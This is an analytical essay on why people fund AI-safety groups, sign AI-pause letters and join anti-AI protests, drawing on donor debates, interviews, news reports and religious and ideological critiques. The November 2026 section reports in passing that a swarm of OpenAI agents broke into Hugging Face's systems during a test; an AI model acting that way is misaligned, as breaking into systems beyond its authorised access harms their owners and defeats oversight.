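One reader of the appeal doubted that the Institute would do more good with the money than a charity giving out malaria nets. Someone pointed to a talk by Anna Salamon, who estimated that the Institute saved eight lives per dollar. Several supporters found the number hard to believe. One worked out that it would take only a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of human extinction for each dollar, or about one in 2,000 for doubling the Institute's annual budget, and thought that was high but not obviously crazy. That rate couldn't hold for long, though, because a billion dollars would then cut the risk by 100 percentage points.

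### The advisers who doubted them

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had already questioned this kind of reasoning. In the June 2010 GiveWell post *Singularity Summit*, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

Paul Crowley, whom MIRI now lists as having given $75,934, replied under the post with a longtermist reason for giving. He argued that for anyone who values total utility, meaning the sum of everyone's well-being, even the best charity for people now alive could hardly compete with a fairly small reduction in existential risk.

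Karnofsky accepted the argument taken literally, but saw an enormous gap between it and giving to any particular organisation. It bothered him that the case for these charities sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. Work that produces something tangible within a few years lets everyone see whether the beliefs behind it are right. He felt that most supporters of existential-risk charities gave this too little weight, and that most other people were too dismissive of the risks.

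He also raised "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody with no evidence promises something so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. The philosopher Nick Beckstead answered by comparing giving to voting. A single vote in a swing state may have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting isn't foolish. A one-in-ten-million chance of cutting existential risk by 1% amounts to a one-in-a-billion reduction, and Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-directed gifts could achieve at least that much. Salamon estimated that a single dollar would do the same. Among seven billion people, a one-in-a-billion reduction saves seven lives on average, which is a poor return on a lifetime's giving if only people now alive count.

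Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't trouble him. He would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number, but he had no number he trusted for the Institute.

The dispute continued under Helm's appeal in December 2011 and turned to how far to discount impressive estimates. Suppose charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and a rough calculation puts one of them at 1,000, give or take 1,000. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is about 1.001, because such a vague calculation should barely change what we already know about charities. Helm objected that this amounts to disbelieving any group that claims to be unusually effective. Karnofsky said he was only asking for extraordinary evidence. Carl Shulman, the Institute's researcher, made the better criticism. He said that charities' results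 don't follow a bell curve, and that a model which treats huge successes as practically impossible would nearly have ruled out the eradication of smallpox.

In a long critique on LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky argued that an AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal could still be extremely dangerous if its designers had made a mistake. He said the Institute had neglected a safer design, a "tool" that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them. He also doubted that the Institute was competent enough for its chosen task. Yudkowsky answered that a tool able to plan better than people would produce plans that people couldn't check. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, agreed with much of the criticism of how it was run and said it was improving.

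### From critic to largest listed donor

Karnofsky said in the December 2011 exchange that the Institute suited GiveWell Labs, a new project for causes that GiveWell's usual method couldn't handle. With money from Moskovitz and Tuna, GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky later led.

Moskovitz and Tuna had broad reasons for giving. When they joined the Giving Pledge in 2010, promising to give away most of their wealth, Moskovitz wrote that he saw his Facebook fortune as a tool for benefiting the world. The couple then hired people to work out how. AI became a priority largely because of their staff's research, and in 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about how important the risks from AI were.

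Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year, with many reservations, and a much larger grant in 2017. Between the two grants, an outside reviewer told it they were excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy said that it would not normally make such a grant to a laboratory for that reason alone, but it also valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive views and long record in the field. It remained sceptical of the research but now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that the work would prove extremely valuable. A one-in-ten chance of a result worth a hundred ordinary grants is worth ten of them on average, and a funder making hundreds of grants can accept that most of them will fail. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $7.7 million more in 2020.

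This was less of a reversal than it appears. In 2010 Karnofsky objected that he couldn't put the Institute's chances above any particular threshold. By 2017 the reviewer had given Open Philanthropy a reason to think those chances were more than negligible. Moskovitz and Tuna's money reached MIRI through advisers who doubted its research, so the size of their contribution is little evidence of whether they share Yudkowsky's fears.

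## Why people sign open letters and join protests

Signing an open letter takes a minute, so people will do it for a weak reason. They also put their names to arguments that someone else wrote. Protests are better evidence of commitment, because marching takes an afternoon and one protester went thirty days without food. But protesters at the same march can disagree with each other as much as people who signed the same letter.

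### Why experts signed the Pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute had asked hundreds of researchers and people in the industry to sign it weeks earlier. Journalists paid attention to Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, but hardly anyone asked the researchers why they had signed.

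For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, interviewed 21 people who had signed an open letter. They report sending 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT, and receiving 37 replies. They wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer reviewed. They let the interviewees read and approve the passages about them.

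Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Several also disagreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought its request and its reasons were both wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that people sign such a document if, on average, it matches what they believe.

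They signed to influence others, and some had the developers in mind. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at Michigan, thought companies did not trust one another enough to stop together. A public call for all of them to slow down gives each a new excuse to do so.

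Other signatories expected the companies to ignore the letter but hoped governments would take notice. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Nearly everyone also wanted the public to pay attention. Baeza-Yates disliked the text but signed because he expected the famous names to attract publicity. James Koppel, one of the few interviewees whose main worry was extinction, said he would do a lot to convince one more person to take the risks seriously.

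The interviewees worried mostly about AI problems they could already see or expected soon. Most brought up jobs, and very few mentioned the environment. Rosman feared that criminals would clone people's voices for fake kidnapping calls. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was concerned about propaganda. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, and Reiner thought that a few companies were already more powerful than most small countries.

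"Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said, though he did not rule it out for the future. But Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind should be enough reason to abandon powerful AI. Most of the others did not expect the apocalypse the institute had warned about. They talked about people alive today and how companies behave, and said very little about future generations. They were also enthusiastic about AI. Steve Petersen, a philosopher, hoped it would help bring fusion energy and cures for cancer, and Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, had entered the field to understand intelligence.

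The paper shows that not everyone who signed a letter about extinction was afraid of extinction, but it can't show how common that fear was. Suppose that 30 of the 37 people who replied put other worries first. The share of all 143 people emailed who did so could then be anywhere from 21%, if everyone who didn't reply feared extinction most, to 95%, if none of them did.

The people who replied probably also differed from those who didn't. Signatories who disliked the text may have been more eager to reply than those who agreed with every line, which would make the signatories look more divided than they were. Professors may also have toned down their remarks before approving them, to avoid sounding alarmist in a paper that printed their names. The students contacted few of the roughly 50,000 people who, by their count, had signed within two months. The institute had not sought out most of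 those people, and some may have signed because the warning about extinction frightened them.

### Shorter letters and wider alliances

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. A short preamble listed worries from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to extinction, so people could sign for different reasons. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it, though they are unlikely to have shared a political programme.

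Some signatories added comments that show they understood the danger in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the ban as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose developers think it might cause human extinction. Prince Harry wrote that AI should serve humanity, not replace it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about technology companies that want to fill people's time with junk and sell advertising. Only Russell's comment was plainly about extinction. But people who volunteer comments for publication are usually used to speaking in public, and the other signatories may have had simpler reasons.

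Organisations can join such a cause for their members' sake. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the protest group PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. A teachers' union's endorsement is evidence about its leaders, but it doesn't show whether a particular teacher fears for her job, her pupils or humanity.

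Employees of AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. A professor risks very little by signing a letter about AI, but an employee may annoy their employer and, if the industry does slow down, lose money on company shares. An employee's signature is therefore stronger evidence of concern, though not necessarily concern about extinction. Employees may want every company to slow down together so that their own can be careful without falling behind, which is the kind of cover Reiner had in mind in 2023.

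### Four protest groups

PauseAI is the oldest of four groups that have organised protests against the race to build superintelligence or the companies in it. The groups differ over what they want and how far they will go to get it.

| Group | Began | What it wants | How it protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | A worldwide pause in developing the most advanced AI, under an international agency | Marches and leafleting; forbids direct action |
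| Stop AI | About 2024 | A permanent international ban on AI as capable as people, and on superintelligence | Non-violent blockades of AI companies' offices |
| Pull the Plug | Winter of 2025–26 | Citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions the British government must carry out | Marches; interrupting industry events |
| Stop the AI Race | By 2026 | A treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence | Rallies in many cities on the same day |

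According to the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026), Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met as members of PauseAI, agreed that its rules were too cautious and started Stop AI in San Francisco. They started it because they wanted to use direct action, which is protest that obstructs or disrupts its target. Both groups feared extinction but disagreed about whether breaking the law would win people over.

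PauseAI's plan depends on governments. *One year of PauseAI UK* explains that very few companies make advanced AI chips, so an international agency could enforce a pause by controlling the chip supply. PauseAI's campaigners write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they want to bring "the catastrophic risk frame" into the mainstream. They report spending $600,000 in total since 2023, which is less than Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute.

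Pull the Plug's founders are Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group says in its *About Us* that it is not "anti-AI". It objects that a handful of American companies make decisions that ordinary people should make, and it proposes that a jury of citizens hear experts and then decide. Someone could support this without any opinion on superintelligence.

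Stop AI used to warn people on its banners and in its chants that AI would kill them all. Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who became leader in autumn 2025, told a student newspaper that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Under him the group began to talk about more than extinction. Kirchner, apparently angry that it was becoming less radical, stormed out of a planning session that November. Hall still felt a moral duty to warn people, but he broadened the message partly because he thought it would attract more recruits. A protest group's slogans are therefore a poor guide to what its members fear, just as the Singularity Institute's appeals were a poor guide to what its donors hoped for.

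### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, a 45-year-old who had left Stop AI the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. For thirty days he took only vitamins and electrolytes. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Dazed's *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* profiled him there with a fellow striker, Denys Sheremet.

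Reichstadter told Morgan that he had first thought in college about the harm a super-powerful AI could do. The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made the fear more concrete. He thought such systems could become powerful enough to control the world even if they weren't conscious. He also publicly demanded that Anthropic repair harm it had already done to society, and when he ended the strike he accused the companies of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race and called governments corrupt and inept. He feared for humanity and distrusted the people in charge, and nothing he said suggests that only one of these motivated him.

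He went without food for thirty days, which leaves little doubt that he meant it. But his fear was not necessarily stronger than that of people who stayed at home. In 2022 he had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He already believed that civil resistance works and knew how to do it. He chose Anthropic because of his view of AI, and a hunger strike because of his past.

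Outsiders easily miss differences in people's motives for protesting or signing letters. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems and how their makers respond, lists a hunger strike and the Pause letter together under general AI ethics issues. That is a reasonable way to sort disputes, but the heading doesn't show that the hunger striker feared machines taking over the world.

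### London, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026), a repost of an MIT Technology Review article, reports "a couple hundred" people. The organisers counted more than 300, according to a press release (PauseAI, 2026). Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and says Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including people who came to the discussion afterwards. Within days, Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) reported that figure as up to 500 marchers.

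The organisers wanted a mixed crowd. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told the marchers that they came from different backgrounds and disagreed about a lot but had all concluded that AI must slow down, and that people should listen to them for that reason. Some campaigners against the present harms of AI suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms, and experimenters have tested this. Lurken thought the two sides should not be set against each other.

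The people whom Transformer's reporter met, together with the person who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) after marching for the first time, had come for very different reasons:

| Who | What worried them |
|---|---|
| Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence | Human extinction, though he doubted that today's models have anything like catastrophic abilities |
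| The first-time protester | Laboratories may soon build superintelligence, and then "everyone will die" |
| A maker of picture books | AI is copying her community's work and replacing the people who make it |
| Her friend | People may one day be unable to make art, or have no need to |
| Andy, a musician | People use AI mostly for frivolous things; he would license only legitimate uses |
| Many other marchers | Data centres and the water they use |

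The speakers' concerns were just as varied. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a legal case against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about the power of technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk. Outside Meta's office, the crowd shouted that it did not trust the companies to protect jobs, data or children.

These protesters agreed on slowing down AI and probably on little else. The first-time protester was otherwise keen on progress in AI and called worries about water use "dumb", but took deepfakes and job losses more seriously. If engineers proved that superintelligence could never harm anyone, that person would have no reason to march again, while the picture-book maker would still have the same complaint. If the companies paid artists generously for their work, she might stop protesting while the first-time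 protester continued.

Extinction Rebellion's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described the cause even more broadly, connecting climate, racial and migrant justice with democratic accountability and blaming one "extractive, individualistic system" for threatening them all. A person with that view sees AI as the latest instance of an old problem. The first-time protester, by contrast, liked the technology and objected to one possible use of it.

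PauseAI campaigners also raise dangers other than extinction. In the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Tom Bibby, who handles the group's communications, said it was "incredibly likely" that everyone would die if anyone built an uncontrollable AI. A fellow campaigner told the newspaper that German law graduates were struggling to find work because firms had given their tasks to AI. She may have cared equally about extinction and job losses, or chosen the danger that readers of a local newspaper would recognise.

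### Protests with little to do with superintelligence

Some protests outside AI companies are about dangers other than extinction. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a small group that gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, at about the time the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, to chant against robot wars and an "AI surveillance state". They objected to what governments might do with AI that works as intended, whereas people who fear extinction mostly worry about AI that does not behave as intended.

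*Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes members of the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, protesting outside the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They were mainly angry about his support for a budget bill, and mentioned data centres and jobs only in passing. In Geneva, activists cited Israel's use of AI in Gaza when they objected to technology companies taking part in a United Nations conference on AI. Including these events in a tally of protests against AI would greatly overstate how many people fear superintelligence.

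A march against Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI was scheduled for 21 March in San Francisco. The novelist Robin Sloan has written in support of a march to "stop AI", but his reasons differed from those of the artists and the people expecting extinction. He wanted societies to take time to understand the technology, and to measure their caution in "countries and years". He did not want to outlaw language models, and thought that businesses and researchers could spend decades using those that already exist. He had been grappling with such models for ten years, so his wish to slow down did not come from ignorance or dislike.

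Some activists came out of the AI industry. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), researchers interviewed several people who had become activists after finding their work with AI frustrating. Lack of agency was a major motive for them. One pointed out that companies can invite people to take part in building a system without giving them any control over it. This complaint resembles Pull the Plug's, but it comes from people who had worked with AI themselves. The study used interviews about people's relations with AI, not a survey of protesters, so it shows that the motive exists but not how common it is.

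### London and San Francisco, November 2026

PauseAI's British branch marched in London again in November 2026, four months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Hundreds of people came, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, which published the Anadolu news agency's interviews with three of them. All three feared extinction. Chris, 33, said the idea sounded like science fiction but that many experts were warning of it, perhaps within a year or two. Josh, 24, thought that an AI smarter than all humans could endanger everyone on the planet. Alastair, 60, expected humanity to lose control, and called the AI competition "an insane race" that nobody would win.

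In February only about a third of the participants whose reasons appear above had come because of extinction. The difference from November might reflect the news, which had made the danger seem closer. It might also reflect the absence of Pull the Plug, since PauseAI UK seems to have organised the November march alone. The reporter's choices matter too, because a reporter looking for a good quotation may pass over someone worried about copyright.

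Three interviews would also be too few to show much even if the reporter had picked people at random. If two thirds of the marchers had come mainly because of extinction, three random marchers would all say so about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). If a third had, all three would say so about 4% of the time. So if the reporter did choose at random, people who came mainly because of extinction were probably not a small minority, but they could easily have been anywhere from half the crowd to all of it.

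About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 14 November, according to an AFP report in Zougla's Greek news story *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). Trazzi, the founder of Stop the AI Race, told them that American and Chinese companies might soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone there, including him. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities for the week before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. Some placards carried the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In May of that year, MIRI had proposed a treaty modelled on the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

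Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, told AFP he was demanding a treaty instead of appealing to companies because if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would. He thought that nothing short of a treaty could save the world from extinction. He did not object to the technology itself, which he called brilliant, and he had used AI to make his placard, which showed robots representing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini dropping out of a race.

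Davis's reasoning is almost the same as that of the 2023 signatories who wanted to give companies cover to slow down, few of whom feared extinction. The belief that nobody can safely slow down alone leads people with quite different worries to make the same demand, which helps explain how they can form an alliance.

Nearly all the evidence about why people protest against AI comes from reporters, and nobody seems to have published a systematic survey of these protesters. Academics surveyed Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests in London with short street interviews and a longer questionnaire to post back. Interviewers at a march can approach every tenth person, for example, rather than whoever looks interesting, and the short interviews show how people who return the questionnaire differ from those who don't. Without such a survey, newspaper interviews can show which motives exist among AI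 protesters, but only very roughly how common each one is.

### What the news did for recruitment

Fournes said that volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face. PauseAI recorded 681 in the week in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The figures come from a newspaper report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article, attributes the report to the Guardian.

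Sign-ups for August and September together were four times the usual number. The weekly figures roughly match this increase. Eight ordinary weeks at 50 volunteers each would bring 400, while seven weeks at 100 and one at 681 would bring about 1,380, or three and a half times as many. By this estimate, about half of the two months' volunteers signed up in a single week.

The timing suggests that Coxon's warning frightened them into joining, but PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Some people may have already been worried for years and signed up only when they learned of the group from a march or a newspaper. Coxon was also an insider turning against his employer, so people who already distrusted AI companies had a new reason to act, even if they doubted that anyone would die.

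The figures come from PauseAI, which has reason to mention its best week if it wants to look like a growing movement. Signing up on a website also takes no more effort than signing a letter. But Fournes said that many existing volunteers were giving much more of their time. These people are still a tiny part of the public that pollsters surveyed after the same events.

The growth rate of protest attendance depends heavily on which events the organisers include. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the numbers at the branch's protests doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a march of 300 in February would lead to about 730 people in November, which is at least consistent with the "hundreds" who came. But a protest in the summer of 2025 drew only a few dozen people, so attendance grew much faster between then and February, when Pull the Plug helped bring people to the march.

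Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined Pull the Plug after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation alarmed her. Soon afterwards she filmed two other activists interrupting an AI industry dinner at a London hotel, where an executive from the chip-maker Nvidia was to speak. It was her first direct action, and she was the most nervous person in her group. She said she wanted to show people that they didn't have to feel powerless. Joining eased the helplessness that came with her fear, which may be why she chose to do something that could not itself have made AI safer.

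Emma feared catastrophe, but she joined Pull The Plug, the group whose published aims have least to do with it. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group's page for the march it called for 5 December 2026, lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres, stolen copyright and environmental damage, and does not mention extinction. Marchers can choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The group had about 300 members in October 2026, mostly aged between 20 and 40, and some had come from climate campaigns. An anonymous donor who works in the AI industry supports it.

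Joseph Miller has suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run the British branch of PauseAI, which exists to prevent extinction from AI. When he handed out leaflets at Brixton underground station in south London one autumn, someone came up to talk every few minutes, and he called it the easiest leafleting the group had ever done. Many of the people who stopped had more familiar worries than extinction, such as children's thinking skills and sloppy work at the office. Young people were more likely than others to mention AI "killing everyone".

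Local campaigns unconnected to superintelligence have grown even faster. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity best known for defending green-belt land, said its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres in the country. These people are defending places they know. Fournes welcomes data centres as something physical to protest against, and he may be right that they will bring people into the wider movement. But a villager who stops a data centre in his valley has got what he wanted, even if the company builds it somewhere else.

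Fournes called direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expected it to repel the public and let the laboratories present their opponents as criminals. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently the first anti-AI protester to do so. Someone had thrown a petrol bomb at Altman's house that April. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), one critic argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism, replied that people too easily confuse those who want to destroy technology by force with those who campaign for rules or a pause. Reichstadter and Fournes both think AI could end human life, but Reichstadter believed that peaceful disruption would win support, while Fournes believes it will lose support.

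## How scholars and critics explain supporters' motives

Donors and protesters say they are motivated by something they fear or hope for. Many scholars and critics look for other explanations. Some think supporters have adopted a religious hope of salvation, some that they have adopted an ideology descended from eugenics, and some that they get money, status or friends from the cause.

### Salvation by machine

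Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known case for religion. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three things in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from this world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people would receive purified bodies to live there. He found them again in popular books on robots and AI, above all those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, worked through the parallel in detail:

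| | Early Jewish and Christian writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| What will end it, and soon | God defeats evil | Evolving technology produces machines far cleverer than people |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world |
| What people become | Angelic beings | Minds copied into machines |
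| The dead | God raises them | Machines simulate them closely enough to count as the same people |

The movement closely resembles a religion, and some supporters acknowledged this. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

Geraci argues that these beliefs not only resemble Jewish and Christian ideas but result from them, because those ideas pervade Western culture. He relies mainly on a comparison with Japan, where Shinto attributes spiritual power to objects as well as people, and where priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. He argues that Japanese writers on robots expect machines to join human society and do not look forward to escaping into them. The comparison is sensible, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading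 by studying ancient Christianity. People dread death in most cultures, and anyone who came to believe that a machine could prevent it would probably start talking about immortality, even without the influence of Jewish or Christian ideas.

Geraci's fieldwork supports the religious explanation less than his reading does. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Several older colleagues had read Moravec's book *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci accepts that robotics research in the West mostly doesn't depend on such promises. He also surveyed hobbyists, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30% had read at least one of the books, which doesn't show that they agreed with it. For a longer study he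 interviewed AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life, according to the Live Forever Club's page on *Apocalyptic AI*. Geraci recalls in *Engineering Prophecies* that Moravec, then working for a company that made warehouse robots, replied by email that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it.

Beth Singler, a British anthropologist of religion, makes a more cautious claim. In 2018 she proposed studying Singularity thought experiments as "implicit religion", a term for commitments that serve some of the functions of a religion for people who consider themselves secular. Her main example was the idea in the post that led to Roko's departure from LessWrong. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it. Singler compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven or hell is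 enough reason to live as a believer. She was studying ideas that circulate online, which can spread because they are horrifying or funny without persuading anyone to donate.

### What anthropologists found among transhumanists

Anthropologists who spent time with transhumanists found more variety among them than religious interpretations suggest. In a review of this work, Farman argues that treating transhumanism as disguised Christianity overlooks what is new in it, such as the belief that a person is a pattern of information. He studied cryonics and was interested in how freezing a body challenges the legal concept of a person.

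Jon Bialecki studied Mormon transhumanists and concluded that Mormon and transhumanist beliefs "rhyme". Both include resurrection and the idea that humans can become gods, and members deliberately build on the similarity. The Russian transhumanists Anya Bernstein studied drew on Soviet science and on cosmism, a native tradition. They disagreed about whether a mind can exist apart from its body. She found them more concerned with kin and the collective than American libertarians were, but like the Americans, they pursued endless life while remaining obsessed with extermination.

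Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, interviewed transhumanists about the futures they expected, and scientists and engineers about whether such visions affected their work. She argues that transhumanism is flexible enough for very different people to campaign together, but that this flexibility also splits the movement.

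These studies show that a single motive is unlikely to explain support, but they don't establish how common each motive is. Anthropologists have mostly asked what sort of people transhumanism turns its followers into, rather than why they joined.

### Where the religious parallel breaks down

Geraci built his parallel on Moravec and Kurzweil, who thought the transformation inevitable and good. The parallel fits people who fear extinction much less well. In Yudkowsky's account, the machine kills everyone, whatever they believe, and people can still prevent it. Marchers who want a treaty to stop superintelligence are asking governments to do so. Geraci has since turned to extinction risk in *Futureproofing Humanity*, a 2026 book listed by Hunger for Wholeness, a podcast on religion and science. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, still uses Geraci's earlier reading of Moravec and Kurzweil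 to explain the dreams of the technology industry.

Supporters also answer that events can refute their claims about the world. That is true of Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates, but religious prophets name dates too. When Michael Anissimov, then the Singularity Institute's media director, urged his readers to give 5% of their income to the cause, one of them compared him with Harold Camping, a broadcaster who had announced a date for the Rapture.

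A better test is how believers respond to new evidence. A group whose prophecy keeps failing has to move its date later. LessWrong readers made their predicted date about forty years earlier while AI was improving quickly, as people would if they were following the progress of the technology. Growing excitement about the end could also make people predict an earlier date, so the test would be more convincing if AI had stalled and readers had become less worried.

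The religious interpretation is most convincing about what members get from the cause. According to The New Atlantis, an American journal critical of transhumanism, Anissimov invited readers to join "an elite group of far-sighted individuals" and offered jobs in the field to anyone who wished to make their lives "actually mean something". People go to church for meaning and fellowship, and Anissimov evidently expected some of his readers to want the same things.

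In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay defending these movements, Ozy Brennan replies that atheists have sought meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community religious, Brennan is "all for religion". This is a good answer to critics who use "religion" as an insult. It also accepts much of what Geraci and Singler say, since neither's account depends on believers being foolish.

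### One ideology with seven names

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that an ideology drives many companies to try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most things a human mind can. They call this ideology TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres is a former longtermist.

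Gebru and Torres argue that the wish for AGI comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, whose blog had called transhumanists nihilists. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres say that second-wave eugenicists hope to do this with technology and promise a utopia of enhanced or artificial minds. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that they also see a religious pattern in the bundle, because it sets utopia against apocalypse.

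Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1957, was a eugenicist and led the British Eugenics Society. A page published by the University of Fribourg goes as far as calling transhumanism "just eugenics in a new guise", and traces it to a 1962 London meeting at which Huxley was a key figure.

But the word did not pass directly from Huxley to today's movement. Farman reports that the next person to take up the idea of the transhuman was Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, in a 1972 book. Ettinger wrote several pages about Huxley's brother Aldous but did not cite Julian. He had begun thinking about defeating death while he was in hospital, after being wounded in the Second World War. To trace the movement's aims to Huxley, a historian would need to show that Ettinger, or the extropians after him,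 got their aims from Huxley as well as the name.

Gebru and Torres's claim is about the ideas behind the race to build AGI, which a protester who wants to stop the race need not share. The claim is narrower than many of its critics and admirers suppose. Globaia, in its notes on their paper, stresses that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds every view in the bundle, and that many people working on AI don't realize how close they are to them.

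The acronym still makes it easy to treat the seven groups as one, and Brennan's main complaint is that Torres does so too. Effective altruists, for example, often accept the arguments about dangerous AI but not transhumanism. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely because he expects the machines to kill everyone, but the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, makes a similar point about longtermism alone, which people can use to criticize the race to AGI or to argue for winning it.

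Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders would find strange. Both think that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as seen by a medieval peasant, who would first notice that both parties believe in elections.

The analogy is good. Liberal democracy helps explain why Americans campaign for votes at all, but it doesn't explain why one of them is a Republican. Similarly, a shared worldview may explain why both men think AI matters more than almost anything else, but it doesn't explain why one wants to speed up its development and the other wants to stop it.

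Brennan says the remaining disagreement is about facts, with people worrying more about AI or climate change depending on whether they believe AI might end humanity within thirty years. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That goes too far, because whether work on AI is more worthwhile than malaria nets can depend on how much future people count, which is a philosophical question.

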